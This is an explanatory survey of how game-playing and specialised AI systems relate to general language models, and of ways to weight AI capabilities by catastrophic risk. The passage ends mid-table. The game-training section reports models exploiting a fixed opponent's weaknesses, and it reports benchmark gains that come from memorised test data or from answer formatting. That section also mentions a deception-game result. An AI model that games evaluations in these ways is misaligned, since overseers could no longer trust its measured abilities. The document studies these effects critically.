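AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements, uses more of AlphaGo's design than any language model discussed so far. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is the list of things left to prove, a move is a command in Lean, and the system loses one point per move, which encourages short proofs. A network suggests moves and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, while a tree search explores the options. Because Lean can verify for certain whether a proof works, AlphaProof avoids much of the difficulty DeepSeek had.

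Several of AlphaProof's other parts came from general AI. Its network began as a language model trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. There were far too few problems in Lean for it to practise on, so a version of Gemini, Google's general model, turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Many of the translations were imperfect, but a system can still learn from trying to prove or disprove a badly translated statement.

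At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a geometry program scored 28 out of 42, one point below gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people first translated the problems into formal language and that some solutions took up to three days. The company also tried a version of Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language and called its results promising.

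A year later, an advanced version of Gemini reached gold without any translation. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) credits an approach "inspired by AlphaGo" in *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's victory. He writes that AlphaProof laid a foundation for the company's most capable general models. He adds that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaZero, but does not name the techniques.

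This account comes from the developer, so it is decent evidence that something carried over, but an anniversary essay is likely to emphasise continuity. DeepMind has not shown how Gemini would perform without those techniques. In 2024 the company was already testing a Gemini system that worked in ordinary language, so the 2025 success may owe more to that project than to AlphaProof.

The movement of people is easier to establish. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the new result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Luong had led the 2024 work on geometry and ordinary-language reasoning, and Lockhart had worked on AlphaProof. Borja Ibarz, lead author on the 2018 Atari paper, also worked on AlphaProof, so the game-playing and mathematics work shared a researcher as well as an algorithm.

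Hassabis recalls knowing, as soon as AlphaGo won, that the technology was ready for scientific problems. The win seems to have given DeepMind confidence to take on predicting protein structures, which it did with AlphaFold. Hassabis describes AlphaFold as a tool that a general model could call when it needs a protein's structure. A model that does this can use AlphaFold's ability without having learned it. He does not say that AlphaFold's methods or skills went into Gemini.

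In AlphaEvolve, most of the influence runs from general AI to a specialised system. Gemini models write computer programs, automatic tests score them, and the system prompts the models for variations on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. The search built around a general model thus outperformed DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor on this problem, since AlphaTensor specialised in such problems but had improved the 4×4 case only for binary arithmetic.

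AlphaEvolve also helped improve the general models it relies on. It sped up one important calculation by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The gain is small, but its source is easier to identify than in most claims of spillover. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system was a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips and had helped mathematicians solve problems posed by Paul Erdős.

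### General models overtake specialists

OpenAI's entries in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, allow a fairly direct comparison between a specialised system and a later general one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, which OpenAI built by giving o1 extra training in programming and a hand-designed strategy for the 2024 contest. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs and grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. It placed in the 49th percentile.

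OpenAI later tried o3, a general reasoning model, on the same problems. Instead of using the elaborate strategy, the researchers had the model make about 1,000 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 that used the most computation. A gold medal required about 360 points.

| System | How it chose programs | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
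| o1-ioi | Hand-made strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation used | 50 | 395.64 |

The third row shows that o1-ioi often wrote a good program but could not identify it among its attempts. o3 was better at checking its own programs. It sometimes wrote a slow but simple program to test the answers of its faster one. It learned to do this during reinforcement learning, without anybody programming it.

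The comparison doesn't prove that specialisation is useless, because o3 was a newer model trained with more reinforcement learning. Within one generation, specialising helped a lot. On the programming website Codeforces, o1 was rated 1673, while o1-ioi, with its extra training and strategy, was rated 2214. The general o3 then reached 2724. OpenAI also tested o3 after the contest, though the problems were newer than the model's training data.

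At the 2025 contest, OpenAI used general models and a much simpler way of choosing programs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reports that OpenAI finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The strongest model it used had just reached gold level in the mathematics olympiad, and OpenAI had not modified it for programming.

Hand-made strategies are still in use. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) reports a gold-level result on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model whose weights are public. The method also generates many programs, groups similar ones and ranks the groups. A technique that the best models no longer need can therefore still help people who use cheaper ones.

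In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, one of the hardest programming contests. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 plus a small amount of software that lets it use more computation.

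Mathematics followed a similar course. OpenAI's and Google's models each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching gold level. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) describes the models as general-purpose. Only Google officially entered, while OpenAI tested its model on the problems separately, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

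TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that Google's model had trained on many solutions to mathematical problems and had received hints on how to approach olympiad questions. The model could still do far more than mathematics, but its result is not evidence that a general model picks up olympiad skill without special preparation.

The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that in 2026, AI models achieved perfect scores under the IMO's official judging for the first time. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. General models have also moved from contests to research. In Google DeepMind's account of the work on Erdős's problems, the mathematician Terence Tao says AlphaEvolve is useful for testing possible inequalities quickly. A counterexample can rule out an inequality,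 and a clearer idea of the answer makes a rigorous proof easier to find.

### What happens to narrow systems

Every part of AlphaGo was narrow, so removing parts of it would not have left a chatbot. AlphaEvolve and o1-ioi, by contrast, are each a general model inside software for a particular task. A company could sell such a product in a form that accepts only programming problems. The product would be narrow under the rule that classes a system by what it can do in the form people use, but anyone who controlled the model could remove the surrounding software and have a general system again.

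The domain test, which checks what a system's skill acts on, is therefore less reliable for narrow products built on general models. For these products, a regulator should also ask what the underlying model can do and who has access to it. The test is still enough for a Go program trained only on Go.

Specialised systems may also give early warning of what general models will soon be able to do. In both olympiads, general models reached gold a year after a specialised system fell short. If a specialised system almost succeeded at a dangerous task, it would be sensible to prepare for general models to succeed soon afterwards. The delay might be much longer outside mathematics and programming, because training in those two fields can rely on quick automatic checks. There might also be no delay, since general models already lead in hacking.

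Narrow systems will probably last longest where an ability depends on unusual data or slow experiments. As of March 2026, Hassabis still expected general models to call AlphaFold for protein structures. But Tu's results with Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that general models have begun to compete with narrow systems in biology too.

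## Experiments that train language models on games

Researchers can test directly whether practice at games makes a general system better at other things. They take a language model, train it only on games, and then give it mathematics and science questions that the training did not cover. A higher score may mean that the model learned something from the games that is useful elsewhere, but scores can also rise for other reasons, so the comparisons in these experiments matter as much as the gains.

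A program describes the position in text, and the model writes its reasoning followed by a move. The program also determines who won, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers, and the supply of games is unlimited.

### SPIRAL

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with only three cards. Each model played both sides, earning 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After 400 training steps, the researchers gave each model eight standard tests, six in mathematics and two in science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 examples of expert play by a larger model.

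| Model | Average score before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, but the gains were large only for the three "base" models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had that training, gained 2.0 points. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4.

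This pattern suggests that the games mostly taught the base models to use knowledge they already had. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won less often at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player choosing random moves, probably because it often failed to state a legal move. Training on all three games raised its average win rate across six games against a Google model from 18.7% to 59.5%. An instruction-trained model won 57.6% without this training. The games' content also seems to have mattered little, since training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average test score to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games did.

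### Why each role needs its own baseline

In many games, one side has an advantage. If the first player usually wins at tic-tac-toe, a first-player win is weak evidence of good play, and training that rewards it fully will reinforce ordinary moves. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game, and judges every result against that average:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

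Here R is the result, b is the running average for that role in that game, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. Training makes the moves more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the average is 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second, a win counts as +0.6 for the first player but +1.4 for the second, who had to overcome a disadvantage.

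Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until its whole answer might be the single word "bet". Its average score on the reasoning tests fell to about 40%, while a model trained with the baselines reached 47%. A short answer can be enough to win a simple game, but writing out its reasoning helps the model with mathematics.

The choice of opponent mattered too. When the model trained against a fixed Google model, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its progress on the reasoning tests levelled off, apparently because it had learned to exploit its opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the win rate stayed near 50%, so the model had to keep improving.

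Liu and colleagues also used another language model to look for shared habits in game transcripts and mathematics solutions. Late in training, 72% of the game transcripts and 71% of the solutions analyzed separate cases. Expected value was calculated in 78% of the transcripts but only 28% of the solutions. These habits may plausibly be what transferred, but mathematicians also work through cases, so finding the habits in both places doesn't show that the model learned them from the games.

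### GameSmith and the comparison with ordinary data

In *GAMESMITH* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether more games would help. They had a language model write the rules of new games, while fixed code handled the rewards and hidden information. A second language model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers discarded any game whose two versions gave different results. This left 26 new games. Adding SPIRAL's three brought the total to 29 families and 336 variants.

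A larger model, Qwen3-32B, first played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its written reasoning and moves. The smaller models then improved through self-play. The researchers measured the results on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects.

The most important comparison used the same teacher and the same amount of text, but replaced the games with ordinary problems in logic, tracking and competition mathematics.

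| Model | Before | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's three games | GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |

Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate the teacher's games raised its score by 17.0 points, only 1.7 more than training it to imitate the teacher's solutions to ordinary problems. The advantage of games was slightly over three points for two of the other models, but Mistral-Nemo did 5.8 points worse with games than with ordinary problems. Averaged over the four models, games had an advantage of about 0.6 points.

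Most of the first-stage gain therefore comes from copying a more capable model's reasoning, whatever the subject. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 62.3% after about 1,000 examples of play, and further examples added almost nothing. Removing the reasoning while keeping the games and the answer format lowered the score to 28.8%, far below where it started.

The mathematics result is the best evidence for transfer from games specifically. Competition mathematics made up 43% of the ordinary problems and none of the games, yet Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7% on the mathematics tests after training on the games and 40.6% after training on the ordinary problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the new games helped because many of them involve arithmetic, such as adding up the value of a hand.

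The second stage needed a new baseline because each of the many variants came up too rarely for its own running average to be reliable. GameSmith combines two estimates:

b = (Kȳ + κm) ÷ (K + κ)

Here ȳ is the average of K other recent results in the same game and role, m is a prediction from the results of related games, and κ sets how much weight the prediction gets. In the main runs, K was typically 4 and κ was 4, so the average and the prediction usually had equal weight. With an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1, the baseline would then be 0.3.

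Self-play with this baseline raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 62.5% to 64.9%, compared with 62.7% using SPIRAL's baseline. The final score is 4.1 points higher than that of the model trained on ordinary problems, but the comparison is unfair because that model had no second stage of training. The second stage could have been reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, which DeepSeek used to train R1.

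### Stratagem and MARSHAL

A win doesn't show whether the model used a general method or a trick that works only in that game. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore had GPT-4 score the reasoning in SPIRAL's three games. Their training signal is A × φ + 0.2ψ, where A is SPIRAL's signal, φ (from 0 to 1) measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ (from −1 to 1) measures whether it gets deeper over the game.

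Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 10% to 20% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and by about 10 points on a programming test. AIME has 30 questions, so the model answered only three more correctly. The experiment is also weak evidence about games, because GPT-4 directly rewarded the kind of reasoning that helps with mathematics.

The same researchers reran SPIRAL with its official code. The trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, another mathematics contest, compared with 50% before training. The original experiment had found a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. Results on such short tests evidently vary a lot between laboratories.

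*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a cooperative card game, Hanabi, and started with Qwen3-4B, which could already reason well. Training on three games raised the model's average score by 2.1 points when it worked alone and by 3.0 to 3.5 points when several copies debated or worked together. When copies worked together, their largest gain on any one test was 10 points on AIME, which is again three questions. When the model worked alone, its score on a test of doctoral-level science fell from 39.4% to 34.9%.

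MARSHAL also supports SPIRAL's finding about opponents. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert played Kuhn poker well but scored zero in every other game.

### Random rewards and memorised tests

A result from outside game research makes all these gains harder to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500, one of SPIRAL's eight tests, still rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

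Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must have had the ability already. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the rule that limits how much each update can change a probability. If an update can raise a probability by at most 20%, a word with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because no probability can exceed 1. The rule therefore restrains rare choices more than common ones, so random updates can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model often reasoned by writing computer code, which helped it answer correctly, and the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%.

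Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest instead that the model's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It never did so on a newer test. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards still steadily improved performance on these, but training with random rewards did not.

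Researchers still disagree about the effects of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasises how updates under random rewards change the model's confidence. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that such rewards can make an ability more usable if the starting model already has it and the prompt brings it out. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open because the studies used different models and settings. These papers all agree that a higher score after training does not necessarily mean the model has learned a new skill.

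This problem could affect the game experiments because most of their models are Qwen models and their tests include MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, which Qwen2.5 had partly memorised. The experiments used the newer Qwen3, which Wu and colleagues did not examine, but it could well have seen the same questions. Two of SPIRAL's results suggest that random reinforcement is not the whole explanation. Octothinker, a Llama-family model, gained 8.0 points, and training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse instead of improvement.

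### Answers in the wrong place

A model can also gain points by changing where it writes its answer. Marking programs often look for the final answer in a designated box, but a base model may state the right answer in an ordinary sentence. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests on other subjects. For four pairs of small models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the usual marking programs but 4.0 points with a program that recognised answers in either place, so 82% of the reported gain came from the change of format. One pair of larger models showed almost none of this effect.

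Game training could cause the same error, because it also teaches models to put their moves in a box. MARSHAL may be an example. More than four-fifths of the gain for the model working alone came from AQUA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, and without it the average gain would have been about 0.4 points. Working alone, the untrained model scored only 39.8% on AQUA, but it scored 80.7% when copies of it debated. Debate may have improved its mathematics, but a gap this large could also mean that the marking program missed many of the answers it gave when working alone. Anyone with the saved answers could check this by marking them again, without new training.

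### Does training in one field help in another?

Outside games, studies of mathematics and programming show that training on one kind of task can improve a model's performance on others, but unevenly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with other kinds of reasoning and with tasks that need little reasoning. Training a model to imitate written solutions often made it worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less, which may explain why it preserved more of the model's other abilities.

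In other studies, training in one field did not always help in others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training helped with puzzles but hurt programming, and training on code sometimes made a base model's answers to other questions unreadable to the marking program. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science benefited most from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables benefited little. Mathematics, code and science are common in pre-training text, so training in other fields may bring out knowledge the model already has. Scores also improved less on harder tests than on easier ones.

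*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also finds that training on mathematics transfers well to other subjects, but that mathematics is the hardest subject to improve by training on others. Results on transfer are too inconsistent to justify assuming that a skill will spread in any particular direction.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training a small Qwen model on puzzle games improved its algebra by 21.8% and its results on a set of cognition tasks by 13.1%, even though it remained poor at the games. Skill at the games is therefore unlikely to explain the gains. The training more likely improved general habits, such as checking constraints and finishing an answer.

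### Agent tasks and dangerous abilities

These experiments show that playing simple text games can improve the reasoning of small language models, but the improvement is modest for models that have already had other training. The models tested had between about 3 billion and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. Models that could already reason gained the least, so the leading systems might gain even less, though none of these studies tested that.

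Catastrophic risk depends more on how well models do long agent tasks than on how well they answer written questions, and the evidence for transfer is weaker for agent tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five simulated settings and tested them in the other four. Training on one setting, a text game about crafting objects in Minecraft, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score in that game by 59 points but lowered its average score in the other settings by 0.7 points. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 47 points in the game and an average of 6.7 points in the other settings. Training in a different simulated world cut the larger model's online shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%.

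*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents tended to get worse in unfamiliar settings as they got better in the one they trained in. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other abilities better than training on a more realistic household simulation. The researchers attribute this to how much information the agent has to process and how far ahead it has to plan. A game can therefore be a good training environment even if it looks nothing like the real task. But these tasks are short, with at most 20 turns in the tests by Xi and colleagues, whereas a cyberattack can take an agent many hours.

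None of the game experiments tested hacking, designing pathogens or persuading people. The closest result comes from SPIRAL, whose model won 84.0% of its matches in Truth and Deception, a game it had not trained on, up from 49.6% before training. But the instruction-trained model won 75.5% without practising any of the three training games. Success in a short game of deception is also weak evidence of whether a model could deceive an official over several months. Evaluators could test whether game training adds to dangerous abilities by giving the same hacking tests to SPIRAL's models and to models trained equally but without games.

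These results apply even less to a stand-alone Go program such as AlphaGo. In SPIRAL, the same weights that choose a move in poker also answer mathematics questions. The model had learned language and much else before it played a game. AlphaGo's networks can't take a question as input, so however well they play, they have no general knowledge for the training to bring out.

A strong Go program would not be an especially useful teacher for a language model. Training against fixed experts worked worse than self-play, and GameSmith's smaller models learned from a teacher's written reasoning, which a Go program doesn't produce. Developers who want to improve a general model with games can generate many simple games, so better Go programs would add little.

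## Scoring capabilities by risk

A government with 20 specialists can't study every new AI system closely, so it has to choose which to examine first. Risk weights would help it choose. A risk weight is a number or rank for how much a capability adds to catastrophic risk compared with other capabilities.

### What a risk weight has to contain

The most obvious component is direct harm, the added chance that someone uses the new ability to cause a catastrophe. Another is spillover, the harm from other systems that the advance helps build or run. A Go program or a chip could add risk only through spillover. Both components should count only the counterfactual effect. If a rival would have published the same method three months later, publishing it now adds three months of risk.

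A capability's risk weight should also be lower the more the capability helps defenders, for example by finding software flaws that companies can then fix. The weight should be higher if the capability spreads easily, because 10,000 groups with a dangerous tool are more worrying than ten. It should also be higher if the advance is hard to reverse, since a company can withdraw a private model but not one whose parameters it has published.

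For small probabilities, these five components fit together roughly as follows:

W = T × [A × (h + s) − B]

Here h is how much the ability raises the yearly chance that a group with access directly causes a catastrophe, and s is the same increase through other systems. A is the number of groups with access, B is the yearly risk that defensive uses remove, and T is the number of years until somebody withdraws the ability or defences catch up.

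Suppose 100 groups use a private model for one year, with h at one in a million, s at half that, and B at 50 in a million. The weight is 100 in a million, or 0.01%. If the developer instead publishes the weights and 1,000 groups use the model for ten years, the risk weight is 1.45%, or 145 times as large, though the model has the same abilities. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a test of ability alone can't give a risk weight.

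### RAND's scoring tool

For most abilities, nobody knows h to within a factor of ten, so assessors often use ranks instead. ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) summarises a tool that RAND published in February 2026 for assessing the use of AI to modify viruses. The tool covers five viral functions, including host range (which species a virus can infect) and transmission. Assessors rate how severe a modification could be and, separately, how much technical capability somebody would need to make it.

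The second rating is useful because it distinguishes a terrible modification that only a few laboratories could make from a milder one that many people could make. It needs frequent revision because better AI agents lower the skill a person needs.

Ranks become misleading when people do arithmetic with them. Suppose a severity of 5 means ten million deaths and a severity of 3 means 1,000, while an ease of 1 means that ten people could make a given modification and an ease of 3 means that 10,000 could. Multiplying the ranks gives 5 for a severe but difficult modification and 9 for a milder, easier one. Multiplying deaths by people gives 100 million and 10 million, so the order reverses. Keeping the two ratings separate avoids this error and is good enough for choosing which designs to study first.

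### Company thresholds

A capability threshold is a single cutoff rather than a scale, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Its "High" level covers abilities that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and its "Critical" level covers those that could open new ones. This is close to the distinction between lowering the barrier to causing harm and raising the ceiling on how severe it can be.

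That version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked since 2023 and now handles through usage rules and investigations of misuse. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These criteria partly overlap with the components of a risk weight, especially direct harm, counterfactual effect and reversibility.

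Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, which also covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, and reasoning that could let a model undermine human control. The two companies therefore disagree about whether manipulation belongs in the same category as pandemics and cyberattacks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separate thresholds for helping people with basic technical training make known biological weapons and for helping experts make new ones. According to METR's investigation, it also has one for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The usefulness of these thresholds depends on what Anthropic does when a model crosses them. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, mainly because it thought pausing alone would leave less careful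 developers in the lead.

Thresholds are easier to act on than a long list of scores, but they can miss the risk from combined capabilities. If different companies separately tested the agent and the biological tool from the earlier protein example, both would fall below the threshold despite their large combined effect.

### Estimates in units of harm

A probabilistic model produces weights that people can meaningfully add and multiply. In the expert-based method described earlier, from the AI-risk non-profit SaferAI, a capability's weight is the total risk with the capability minus the total risk without it. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, for example, AI help for an extra tenth of science and engineering graduates had a weight of about 0.85 percentage points a year.

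This precision comes with a very wide range. Suppose an analyst multiplies four terms and each could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product could be about nine times too high or too low (3 to the power √4), so the top of the range is 81 times the bottom. If experts are too pessimistic about everything at once, the error is larger. Righetti's own range included the possibility of no effect.

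Comparisons can be more reliable than the individual estimates. If two hacking agents would attract the same attackers and face the same defences, an error in the number of attackers affects both weights equally, so it doesn't change their order. Comparing a hacking agent with a biological tool is much harder, because almost every term is different.

### Four advances and two rankings

The choice between adding and multiplying scores can matter more than small changes to them. The table gives four hypothetical advances a score from 0 to 5 on each of four factors. "Harm" is the worst outcome the advance could plausibly contribute to, directly or through other systems, and "permanence" is how hard that outcome would be to reverse.

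| Advance | Harm | Weakness of defences | Spread | Permanence | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger Go program, freely available | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Biological design tool, open but hard to use | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 100 |
| Cheaper chip | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 60 |
| Hacking agent, available only as a private service | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 72 |

Adding the scores ranks the Go program first, because nobody defends against it, anyone can download it and nobody can recall it. Multiplying them ranks it last and reverses the order of the hacking agent and the chip.

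Multiplying is the right rule when a catastrophe requires every factor. If an attacker can do no harm with a program, having a million copies doesn't help. For the same reason, the chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of completing each step. Adding is right for separate routes to catastrophe, which is why the formula for W adds direct harm and spillover before multiplying by the number of groups.

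An assessor could still add scores if each extra point meant ten times as much of the underlying quantity, as on an earthquake scale, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. But zero has no logarithm, so the assessor would first have to remove the Go program, which the domain test does.

The products in the table are still products of ranks, so the gap between 72 and 60 means very little. The chip's position is the least reliable, because its harm depends entirely on what people run on it. A better method is to score the other systems with and without the chip. If cheaper computing raised the hacking agent's spread from 3 to 4, its product would rise from 72 to 96, and the chip would account for the extra 24. The biological tool might need so little computing that its score wouldn't change.

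Release decisions also change the scores. If the developer published the hacking agent's weights, spread and permanence could both rise to 5. The product would then be 300, three times the biological tool's score.

### Training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Assessing every factor is slow, and people can disagree about the results, so a single measurable number is appealing. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the simplest option. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on the choice of test.

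Training compute has become a poor guide to ability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable anywhere, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic has recommended a regulatory cut-off of 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶.

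The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The post calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

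Any fixed limit on compute also weakens over time because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, as Epoch AI explains. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and one month.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures results instead of inputs. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index uses item response theory, which puts test-takers and tests on one scale. In a common version, a model of ability C solves a question from a test of difficulty D with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Because each test has its own place on the scale, a model can get a score without taking all of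 them.

The index picks up progress that training compute can miss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But a single score doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. A system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking could score the same as one with the opposite strengths, though it would be much less useful to a criminal.

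### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure, which is how well a network predicts a very large body of data. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI methods draw on the intelligence that comes from training a network to make these predictions, so their accuracy should show how fast the underlying technology is advancing.

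A model's pre-training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that loss, and lower is better. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. The test data were computer code kept out of training, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the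 correct token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% at 0.76, a small change for such a large difference in what the models could do.

Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for such limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up.

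The measure has some support outside OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural metric for limits. Another METR employee considers it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Perplexity captures those gains when they improve pre-training.

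Pachocki acknowledges four problems with the scores: they are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to tests that people can act on, they leave out progress after pre-training, and nobody knows how low they can go. The second problem is especially serious for a risk weight. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observes that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 might therefore come well before a dangerous ability or just after it.

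### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. In the accompanying essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomes OpenAI's openness and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. To show this, Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (reported in Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

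| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
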